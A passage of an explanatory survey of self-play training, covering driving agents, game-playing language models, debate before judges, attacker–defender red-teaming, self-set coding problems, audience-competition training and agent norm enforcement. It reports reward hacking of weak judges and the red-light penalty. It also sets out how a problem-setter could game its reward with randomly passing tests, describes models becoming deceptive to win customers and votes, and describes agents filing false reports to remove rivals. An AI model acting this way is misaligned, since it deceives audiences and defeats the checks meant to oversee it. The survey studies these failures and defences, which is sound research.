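The drones also learned to overtake and block. In one real race, the leader flew wide approaching a gate and forced its rival outwards into the frame. The crash penalty in this reward applies to the drone that crashes, not to the one that forces the crash. Pasumarti and colleagues count the block as evidence of strategy, though a steward in a car race might well have penalised it.

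Like GT Sophy, the drone struggled against unfamiliar opponents. It drew all three of its real-world races against a weaker policy that had trained with rewards for progress and overtaking. The weaker policy's behaviour led the drone to crash near the start of one race and while clearly ahead in the other two. The researchers suggest more variation in training and adapting to the opponent during a race. Three races per pairing are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

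### Driving with no race to win

Ordinary driving has no winner, but self-play can teach cars to share a road, and designers still have to work out how to write good conduct into the reward. In Gigaflow, a large self-play project from 2025, cars reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar method with a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real vehicle. Their cars earned points for reaching places along a route and lost points for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, among other things.

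Some cars avoided the red-light penalty by driving through the oncoming lane. The simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that entered the junction, and a car lost points if it crossed the line on red. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in a separate test simulator and attributed about 16% to cars avoiding the line this way. Most of the others arose because the test simulator defined a violation differently. The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red in any lane. Like the penalty for any contact in Gran Turismo, this would cover cases that the narrower rule misses.

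An agent won't necessarily find a loophole. Gigaflow's cars rarely ran red lights, although as far as Sisask and colleagues know, its lights and penalties worked in much the same way.

The reward had no term for giving way at a junction. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other behind a line where it should have given way. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the line from the cars changed which one gave way in only one test. The cars had learned through self-play to avoid each other, but they had not learned the traffic rule. Habits like these can work among copies of the same agent, as the private conventions of Diplomacy agents did, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to stop.

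The missing rule is hard to add because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to tell whether a car yielded. They can check whether it stopped at the line, but they do not want it to stop when the road is clear. What the car should do depends on what the other driver is doing, as does blame for a racing collision.

More training does not necessarily prepare a self-play driver for other kinds of drivers either. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports tests of self-play drivers over 100 billion training steps, with a simple reward and a more complex one. The drivers rarely caused collisions among others like themselves, but caused them more often in traffic controlled by a standard car-following formula.

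Gigaflow's remedy was to give each car its own weights for reward terms such as the collision penalty, so the learner meets both careful and careless drivers. Sisask and colleagues did the same and found that about half of all collisions involved a car whose collision weight was in the lowest tenth of the range. The other car's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver can only partly make up for a careless one. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* adds that the design problem remains, since somebody still has to choose the range of weights.

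Human driving can supply some of what the reward leaves out. In *SPACeR* (2025), a model trained to drive like people provides part of the reward during self-play. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that 30 minutes to three hours of recorded driving was enough to improve coordination without hand-designed extra rewards. Both methods resemble the penalty that kept Diplomacy agents close to human play. The second paper's coordination tests used stand-ins for human drivers, so they do not show how people would respond to these cars on a real road.

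## Language models trained by self-play: games, debates and self-set problems

A language model can play a game by reading a description of the position and writing its move, so a copy of the model can serve as its opponent. Researchers who train models this way usually care less about the game than about whether competition makes the model better at something else, such as mathematics, sound argument or repairing software. That depends largely on what decides the winner, which may be the rules of a game, a judge who can be misled, or a program that checks answers to problems the model has set itself.

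### Games with fixed rules

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a miniature game in which each player holds one card. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. It received a reward only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One network played both sides, and its instructions specified which player it was.

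The two seats are not equally good. Suppose that the model currently averages +0.4 when it moves first in tic-tac-toe, and therefore −0.4 when it moves second. A win from the first seat then says less about the quality of the moves than a win from the second. SPIRAL corrects for this by keeping a separate running average, b, for each seat in each game. After a game with result R, the average becomes

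b ← αb + (1 − α)R,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly it changes. The model then trains on R − b instead of R. In the example, a win counts as +0.6 from the first seat and +1.4 from the second, while a loss counts as −1.4 and −0.6. In a zero-sum game, a single average over both seats would always be close to zero. The correction makes the learning signal less noisy, and the model still trains only to win.

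Without the separate averages, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 training steps, and an answer might contain only the word "bet". Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse". The models' average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, while with the correction it rose from 40% to 47%. Training itself collapsed here, whereas the agents in Dota 2 and StarCraft II risked forgetting strategies. The rules still identified every winner correctly, but the signal had become too noisy to learn from. The reward also gave the model no separate reason to keep writing out its thoughts.

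The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
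| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Surprisingly, self-play on tic-tac-toe and simple poker improved the models' mathematics. The large gains went to the three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, while the other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have brought out existing abilities, as ordinary further training would have. The game results also suggest this. Self-play raised the smallest model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model without self-play already won 57.6%.

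Liu and colleagues looked for habits that the model might have carried over from the games. Late in training, it worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. This evidence is only suggestive, because a language model classified the habits, and a habit that appears in both places may not have started in the games.

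The opponent also mattered. A model trained only against the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning tests than one trained by self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit a fixed opponent. The higher win rate could just as well reflect better play, so their conclusion depends on the model's smaller gain on the reasoning tests.

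### Draws and generated games

Two competent players always draw at tic-tac-toe. A draw can still be informative if other moves would have lost. If the model averages −0.4 when it plays second, a draw, which scores 0, counts as +0.4 after that average is subtracted. But once every move the model considers leads to a draw, it has nothing left to learn from the result, whatever average is subtracted.

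Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, measured how often this problem might arise. They compared SPIRAL's three games with a larger collection that they had generated with a language model. These are the shares of training games that ended in a draw during the first and last 20 of 200 training steps:

| Model | SPIRAL's games, first | SPIRAL's games, last | Generated games, first | Generated games, last |
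|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1% | 25.0% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5% | 30.7% | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 12.7% | 29.4% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9% | 30.7% | 2.7% | 11.1% |

The two sets of runs also averaged results differently. When Li and colleagues used SPIRAL's averages with the generated games, the draw rate still ended at only 11% to 15%, so the choice of games explains most of the difference. Even with draw rates of 25% to 31%, self-play on the three original games still raised the smallest model's score on a set of 13 reasoning tests by 1.9 points.

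To create a game, one copy of GPT-5 wrote the rules and another wrote the code. The second copy could fill in only certain parts of a template, such as which moves are legal and who has won. Fixed code handled the rewards and hidden information. A different model wrote a second version from the same rules. Tests rejected a game if the two versions ever produced different results, or if fewer than a quarter of matches between two simple score-maximising programs had a winner. A negotiation in which no trade could benefit both players, for example, would always end in a draw. This process added 26 games to SPIRAL's three, and changes to their rules, size and notation produced 336 variants.

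There are so many variants that the model plays each one too rarely for a separate running average to be reliable, so GameSmith combines the average result of the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the features of all the games seen so far. In the main experiments, each game was played five times per step, and the other four results together carried the same weight as the prediction. The reward was the result of the game, except that an excessively long response scored −1.5.

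Self-play accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Qwen3-4B-Base initially averaged 45.5% on the 13 tests. Imitating a larger model's play and reasoning raised this to 62.5%, and self-play raised that to 64.9%. With SPIRAL's averages, self-play reached only 62.7%. On the other three models, GameSmith's self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Li and colleagues report results from selected checkpoints for self-play but from the final version for imitation. This slightly favours self-play, so the smallest gains are weak evidence that it helped.

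### Debates before a judge

Unlike games, most questions have no rules that determine which answer wins. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two copies of a model defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They hoped that debaters would point out flaws the judge would have missed, making it easiest to win by defending the truth. But the judge can be wrong, and a debater trained only to win will learn to say whatever persuades the judge, even if it is false.

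Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested self-play debate on questions about short stories. Both debaters could read the story, while the judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages of it that they quoted. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Each made an opening speech, then a second after seeing its opponent's first. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side, and training also penalised straying too far from the starting policy.

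The untrained debater won 31% of debates against other versions, and the fully trained one won 67%. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate when both sides used the trained debater, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were correct. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a "consultant" to persuade the judge of an assigned answer without facing an opponent. The consultant also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

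After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less, though their decrease was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from their first. The debaters' new skills also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge, and their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the judge they trained against.

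Debate improved the judge's accuracy mainly by showing it evidence for both answers, rather than through rebuttals. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when its verdicts on two opposing consultants were averaged, and 75% when it read both consultants together. With debaters it was right 77% of the time, and debates in which each debater gave only one speech worked just as well. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the opponent also helped during training, because repetition and unsupported claims look weak beside a better argument.

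Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a more difficult case, in which a weaker model judges solutions to mathematics problems. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote a solution, and another critiqued it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, its writer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training never used the correct answers, but the researchers used them to check whether the judge was being fooled.

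When the solution-writer trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. It had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, an example of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. The stability matters more than the roughly two-point gain in peak accuracy, because in a real task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

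The critic helped only because the designers restricted it. In early experiments its critiques grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited it to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points when it exceeded the limit. They believe that without such restrictions, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. But a short limit may prevent the critic from explaining a real mistake. With an even weaker judge, exploitation came sooner, though letting the solution-writer reply to the critic compensated for this.

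A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues had less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The set-ups differed, however. The model in the Wells study had almost mastered its easier problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

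Winning a debate is evidence of being right when the judge can check the decisive evidence, an able opponent has a reason to supply it, and exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found some support for this, since models were most persuasive when they defended positions they appeared to hold. But they sometimes produced better-quality arguments for the opposite side, so a judge who rewards polish could choose wrongly. Winning shows only that the speaker was persuasive when nobody challenges them or when length and confidence sway the judge more than evidence. Models tuned to win customers or votes face audiences with similar weaknesses.

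A debater might also make its argument so complicated that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the error. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might learn to do this. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still described preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open challenge, and proposed using more than one judge.

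### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also train a model to resist people who try to obtain harmful answers. In Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model alternates between attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. The attacker writes requests intended to draw out an unsafe response, the defender answers them, and a separate model judges whether the answer is safe.

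A defender that trains on a fixed list of attacks may learn to recognise only those attacks, and an attacker with a fixed target may keep repeating the first trick that works. Training both together keeps changing the problem each one faces. Liu, Jiang and colleagues reported that joint training produced more varied attacks and a more robust defender than training against a fixed opponent. They also proved that if training reached a Nash equilibrium, the defender would answer every attack safely.

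Real training only approximates an equilibrium, and "safely" here means whatever the judging model classifies as safe. As with KataGo, a defender's success against its own training partner is weaker evidence of robustness than its success against a new attacker trained against the frozen defender. The reward also needs to cover more than safety, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing every request.

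### Setting problems for oneself

In 2025 Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, in which one model both sets programming problems and solves them, so nobody has to supply any. As the setter, it might write a short Python program and an input. A computer runs the program to get the output, which the model, now the solver, has to predict. The solver scores for correct answers, and the setter scores most for problems that are hard but not impossible.

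*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to real software. The setter breaks a working program, removes the tests that would reveal the fault, and supplies a script for running the tests. The solver receives the broken program and the removed tests, and has to repair the code until all the tests pass. Automatic checks confirm that the tests passed on the original program, that some fail on the broken one, and that every file the setter changed contributes to the fault.

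The designers also blocked two shortcuts for the solver. The system restores the original test files before marking a repair, in case the solver has altered them. It deletes the program's version history, where the solver could have looked up the correct code.

The solver scores +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The setter's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts, typically eight, that succeed:

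- −1 if the problem fails the automatic checks
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

If two of eight attempts succeed, the setter scores 0.55 and the solver averages −0.5. When some but not all attempts succeed, the two rewards almost cancel out, as in a zero-sum game. But if no attempt succeeds, both sides are penalized. Without that penalty, the setter could win every time by setting an impossible problem.

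The penalty is one reason not to call this self-play in the game-theoretic sense, even though one model plays both parts. In Go, a player can keep beating an improving opponent only by playing better Go. A setter aims instead to keep the solver at a particular success rate, which it can do without teaching the solver anything. The setter also helps write the test that decides who wins. Wei and colleagues therefore expect that enough self-play can lead to superhuman skill in games like Go and chess, but argue that a sufficiently clever setter could halt learning.

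### How a setter could win while the solver learns nothing

The setter's ideal problem follows from its reward. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the setter expects to score

1 − 1.8 · [p + (1 − p)⁸].

The last term is the chance that all eight fail. The expected score is −0.28 at p = 0.05 and 0.09 at p = 0.5, and it peaks at about 0.37 when p = 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best success rate at around 0.2. The setter therefore scores highest with a problem that the solver gets right about once in four or five attempts, whatever the problem is about.

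The easiest way to do this is to write a test that passes at random with that probability, whatever the solver does. If the designers require tests to give the same result every time, the setter can calculate a seemingly random result from the text of the solver's code, so that the same repair always gets the same result but different repairs pass or fail by chance. If the original program must pass, the setter can add an exception for it.

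Fixing the tests in advance would not completely solve the problem. The setter could still put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver could never find it. The solver could then not improve its result, though it could worsen it by breaking something else.

A setter with fewer options could still keep adjusting the difficulty of one narrow kind of problem. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the setter only has to add more digits as the solver improves. The setter could also join several problems and require the solver to get them all right. A solver that succeeds at each part 80% of the time completes a chain of six 26% of the time. If it improves to 90% on each part, a chain of 13 brings its overall success rate back to 25%. The setter can therefore stay near its maximum reward without giving the solver any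 new kind of problem.

These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues did not report seeing them in training. The setter would have to discover them, perhaps by understanding how its own training works. The setter may also have had little incentive to do so in these experiments. When the researchers rewarded it only for producing a valid problem, ignoring the solver's success rate, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a success rate based on a few attempts is too noisy for the setter to learn much from.

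The trained model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It also did better than the same model trained with problem descriptions and tests prepared by people. Training only as a solver on previously generated problems helped less, and training only as a setter made the model worse. Variety was already a difficulty, since the setter mostly made trivial one-line changes when simply told to add a bug. The solver learned more when the setter was told to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements.

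Wei and colleagues recommend deliberately limiting how well the setter can play its game, by basing problems on a large variety of real programs and not letting the setter move far from its original instructions. They also advise against using this method to improve ordinary language, because two copies of a model could develop efficient ways of communicating that people don't understand, like the private conventions of self-play Diplomacy agents.

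Another possible remedy is to reward the setter for problems that differ from those in earlier rounds as well as the current batch. The reward would also have to discount superficial differences, such as making a multiplication problem longer.

### Filtering problems before training

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the reward with those of the filter that decides which problems enter training. Their solver predicted the output of Python programs, as in Absolute Zero. The filter accepted a program only if it ran successfully and produced the same output twice. Without the filter, anything in a readable format entered training.

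In some runs, the researchers scored the solver by comparing its answers with the true output. In others, the solver answered each question 16 times, and the reward for an answer was the share of the 16 that agreed with it. If 12 answers matched, each of those earned 0.75, even if they were wrong. The setter scored more when the solver did badly, judged either by the true output or by the output the setter had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiments in a tiny artificial language whose programs always produce a single, unambiguous number. The last two columns show accuracy after training.

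| Setter uses | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

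Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. Every tested combination of rewards improved the model when the filter was on, even one that rewarded the solver only for agreeing with itself, but every Python run collapsed when the filter was off.

The runs failed for different reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn the maximum by giving the same wrong answer 16 times. Once it does, all 16 answers earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes it towards a better one. In these Python runs, the solver reached nearly perfect agreement and almost zero accuracy within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for the true output failed because the unfiltered problems often had no stable answer. For example, some programs printed items in an unpredictable order, so even a correct solver could not reliably match the recorded output.

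Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more for stability than the reward. The Python results support this, but the results in the artificial language show that the reward also matters. Without the filter, a solver trained in that language and rewarded for the true output stayed near its starting accuracy, while one rewarded for agreement got much worse. The language makes every output unambiguous, which is part of what the filter is for. The filter needs a computer that can run the problem, so it cannot be applied directly to essays or political arguments.

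In the unfiltered Python runs that rewarded agreement, the solver collapsed sooner when the setter was better informed, using the true output rather than its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to the informed setter writing cleaner, more orderly problems, on which the solver found it easier to agree with itself. The effect occurs only when there is no filter and the solver is rewarded for agreement. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the difference was in the speed of collapse. In the artificial language, the run with the informed setter finished with higher accuracy, 38% against 18%.

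When a filter lets some bad problems through, the damage can go unnoticed for some time. Pu and colleagues admitted a fixed share of the problems that should have been rejected, in runs where neither role used the true output for its reward. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, although its test results held up. With 40% admitted, the solver's ability to predict program outputs collapsed, but its average score on a wider mixture of tests was still close to the starting level.

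## Language models competing for an audience, and rules to restrain them

In a debate, an opponent can point out a false claim and the judge can ask for evidence, but a shopper comparing two advertisements often has only the advertisements to judge by. A language model trained to win that shopper's choice benefits from inventing selling points unless something makes the shopper doubt them.

El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained models to compete for customers, votes and likes, and found that they usually became more persuasive and less honest. The sociologist Georg Simmel distinguished this kind of competition, for a third party's favour, from fighting an opponent directly. The title refers to Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* traces the reference through a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the name for contests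 in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep up with the others.

### Training on the winning message

El and Zou used two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model read a description of an electronics product sold on Amazon and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the elections task, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task, it turned a news article into a post. The model had instructions to attract buyers, voters or likes, but also to stay faithful to the source.

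Training used 1,024 sources for each task and worked as follows:

1. The model writes two messages from the same source, reasoning in writing before each one.
2. Twenty simulated people read both messages, write down their thoughts and choose one. GPT-4o-mini plays all 20, using a short description of each character.
3. The message that most of them prefer becomes a training example, together with the reasoning behind it. The other message is discarded.
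4. The model trains on the winning examples, which makes it more likely to write similar messages.

Both messages come from the same model and only the audience's choice matters, so this resembles one round of self-play with a win-only objective. El and Zou call the method rejection fine-tuning. They also tried a second method, text feedback, in which the model learns to predict what the audience thought. Training then reduces

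−log p(winning message | source) − λ Σ log p(tᵢ | source, both messages), summed over the 20 people.

Here p is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, tᵢ is what person i wrote, and λ, set to 1, controls the weight of the second part. A comment may identify the sentence that made one pitch better, which a vote for that pitch can't do.

The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the original product descriptions, so they could not check one against the other. They were also unusual. One example character is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves playing with her dog Toto.

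### The headline figures and the rates behind them

El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources. GPT-4o then looked for harmful content in each model's messages. The abstract gives three main results, which El and Zou repeated when they presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026:

- a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing
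- a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation
- a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation

Each pair reports the gain and the increase in harm in different units. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons instead of 50%. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs, while the table keeps each run's results together.

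| Task | Model and method | Comparisons won | Harmful messages before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
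| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

"Harmful" here means misrepresentation in the sales rows and disinformation in the others.

A commenter on Language Log complained, with some justification, of "spurious precision" in the percentages. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o judged the messages three times, and its estimate for the untrained Llama varied from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider range than the reported increase. The social media result for Qwen is much firmer. The number of posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, and the three rounds of judging agreed closely.

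Llama is the main exception, since its rate of disinformation fell as it won more likes. Qwen's rate almost tripled, but after training it was still lower than Llama's.

### What counted as harm

To identify disinformation, GPT-4o checked whether a message contained a number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source, which is a narrower test than the deliberate falsehood the word suggests. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The test would miss a false statement without a number, and a model could improve its result by using fewer figures.

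The sales question used wording from American consumer law. It asked whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct likely to count as unfair or deceptive, but did not directly ask whether the pitch contradicted the product description. El and Zou's example of deception is a pitch for a watch case, which the model described as silicone although the source did not mention the material. GPT-4o also checked election speeches for populist language, such as promises to "take back" something, which isn't necessarily dishonest. The frequency of such language in Qwen's speeches rose from 26.7% to 30.0% with rejection fine-tuning.

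El and Zou checked 20 messages by hand for each of the five questions. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 for four questions and on 16 of 20 for the fifth, which concerned encouragement of unsafe behaviour. That is reasonable agreement, but each check included only ten messages without the problem, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. Such a rate would be enough to produce some of the rates in the table.

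### Did competition cause the harm?

El and Zou found that harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. They also report a strong correlation between winning and harm in eight of the ten, but each correlation is based on at most three data points (the untrained model and its two trained versions).

Qwen's sales results weaken the idea of a bargain because, after rejection fine-tuning, its pitches became more deceptive but won almost exactly half of the comparisons. Training a model on its own output may cause some drift regardless of which messages win. Comparing the model with a control trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

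The results were less consistent when El and Zou replaced the characters with demographic profiles that listed attributes such as age, education and income. On average, the models gained more with this second audience than with the first, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 comparisons, compared with 18 before. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in every comparison with both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in the elections task did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

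The experiments therefore show that training on an audience's choices can make a model less faithful to its source even when its instructions forbid this. They do not establish how much honesty a model generally loses for a given increase in wins. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish fabrication because they can check claims elsewhere. Real customers can also return a product that turns out not to be silicone, but the simulated customers had no product to inspect or return.

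The race to the bottom in the title also requires several competitors to adopt the same training. A seller with a trained model gains customers from one without. If both sellers use trained models, they divide the customers about evenly again, but any extra deception remains. In the sales task, Llama's two trained versions came within half a percentage point of an even split, which is consistent with this. Neither seller could safely return to the untrained model alone, so any remedy would have to be a rule that applies to both.

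### Competitors who can report one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tried to restrain competing agents by letting them report one another to the platform. The platform set written policies and could remove agents that broke them, but it relied on the other agents to notice violations. Ye and Steinhardt used three simulated environments:

- **Social media marketing.** Groups of 16, 32 or 64 agents advertise products taken from El and Zou's collection. In each round, 64 simulated users can each vote for one post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The policies, adapted from Meta's, forbid deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
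- **Chatbot competition.** Agents meet in pairs and answer the same user's request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner scores 1. The policies come from OpenAI's and cover accuracy, privacy and harmful requests.
- **Fishing.** Groups of 4 to 20 agents share a lake. Each can take up to 100 fish per round, and its reward is its catch. The policies, adapted from a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honest reports.

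In the first two environments, agents compete for a limited number of votes or wins. In the fishing environment, they can also destroy the resource. The lake holds at most 3,000 fish, and if P fish remain after a round's catch, the stock grows by 0.3 · P · (1 − P/3,000). This growth is at most 225 fish a round, so 20 agents could each take about 11 a round indefinitely. If each agent takes 100 from a full lake, the stock falls to 1,200 after one round and the fishery collapses in the next.

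Each run had equal numbers of "good" and "bad" agents. Some of the bad agents came from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to these environments. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave in other areas too. The good agents facing these bad agents had trained on secure code and good advice.

Other bad agents were bad only because of their instructions. The mildest instructions were to dominate and ignore ethical constraints. A second version also hinted that they could use the enforcement system to remove rivals, and a third directed them to use the reporting tool for this purpose. Their good opponents were instructed to follow the policies and report violations.

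These agents had instructions to pursue a reward and could see their recent results, but none were trained to win. Their weights stayed fixed throughout the 15 rounds.

### False reports

In the simplest system, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the policies more often than the good ones, and in marketing and chatbot competition they also filed many false reports. The platform therefore removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting a rival because its product competed with their own.

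In the fishing environment, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt think this was strategic, because an agent that overfishes harms everyone else, while in the other environments any rival is worth removing. Another, simpler explanation is that every agent in the fishing environment could see the others' catches, so real violations were easier to spot.

When agents were bad only because of their instructions, the mildest instructions raised false reports only modestly in marketing and chatbot competition. In those two settings, the rate came close to that of the fine-tuned agents only once the instructions hinted at using the enforcement system. In fishing, however, even the mildest instructions led to so many false reports that the platform removed most agents within three rounds.

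A language model checked whether each accused agent had broken a policy, and the report counted as false if the model found no violation. The model missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a more expensive judge identified, so some reports it counted as false were probably correct. This makes the exact rates of false reporting uncertain, but it does not explain why agents wrote that they wanted to eliminate the competition.

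More competitors did not lead to more abuse. The rate of false reports by fine-tuned bad agents stayed about the same with 16, 32 or 64 agents in marketing and chatbot competition, and showed no clear trend in fishing. Showing marketing agents more of their rivals' posts did not change the rate either. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reporting may benefit agents at any level of competition, or that current models don't adjust to how much competition they face.

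The number of agents is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent gains by removing a rival. With 64 votes to share among 16 agents, removing one rival raises the average from 4 votes to 4.27, a gain of 6.7%. With 64 agents, the gain is only 1.6%. Adding agents therefore makes winning harder but reduces what an agent gains from each false report.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest system with four others:

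1. **Naive** removes every reported agent.
2. **Checked** asks a very small language model whether the accused broke a policy, and removes the accused only if the answer is a clear yes.
3. **Backfire** makes the same check, but removes the reporter if the report fails it.
4. **RepVote** gives each agent a reputation that depends on its past reports, and pays more attention to reporters with good reputations.
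5. **EscRepVote** works in the same way, but each further false report costs the reporter more than the last.

Checking reports does not fully protect honest agents, because the small model that checks them makes mistakes and a false reporter can keep trying. If it wrongly accepted 5% of false accusations, an agent that faced 20 of them would have a 64% chance of removal. Backfire stops repeated attempts but treats an honest mistake as harshly as sabotage.

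The two reputation systems instead limit how often an unreliable reporter can trigger a check. An agent's reputation is

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + φ(f)),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker accepted, f is the number that it rejected, and φ(f) is the penalty for the rejected ones. The starting values are α = 2 and β = 1, so a new agent has a reputation of 2/3. Each time an agent files a report, the system adds its reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. When this score reaches 2/3, the system checks the accused, updates the reputation of everyone who contributed a report and resets the score.

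RepVote uses a symmetric penalty, φ(f) = f. EscRepVote charges k for the first false report, 2k for the second, and so on, which gives φ(f) = k · f(f + 1)/2. With k = 3, after one valid report and two false ones:

- Under the symmetric rule, ρ = 3 / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50.
- Under the escalating rule, ρ = 3 / (3 + 1 + 9) = 0.23.

A new agent can trigger a check on its own, but it takes two agents with a reputation of 0.50, or three with a reputation of 0.23.

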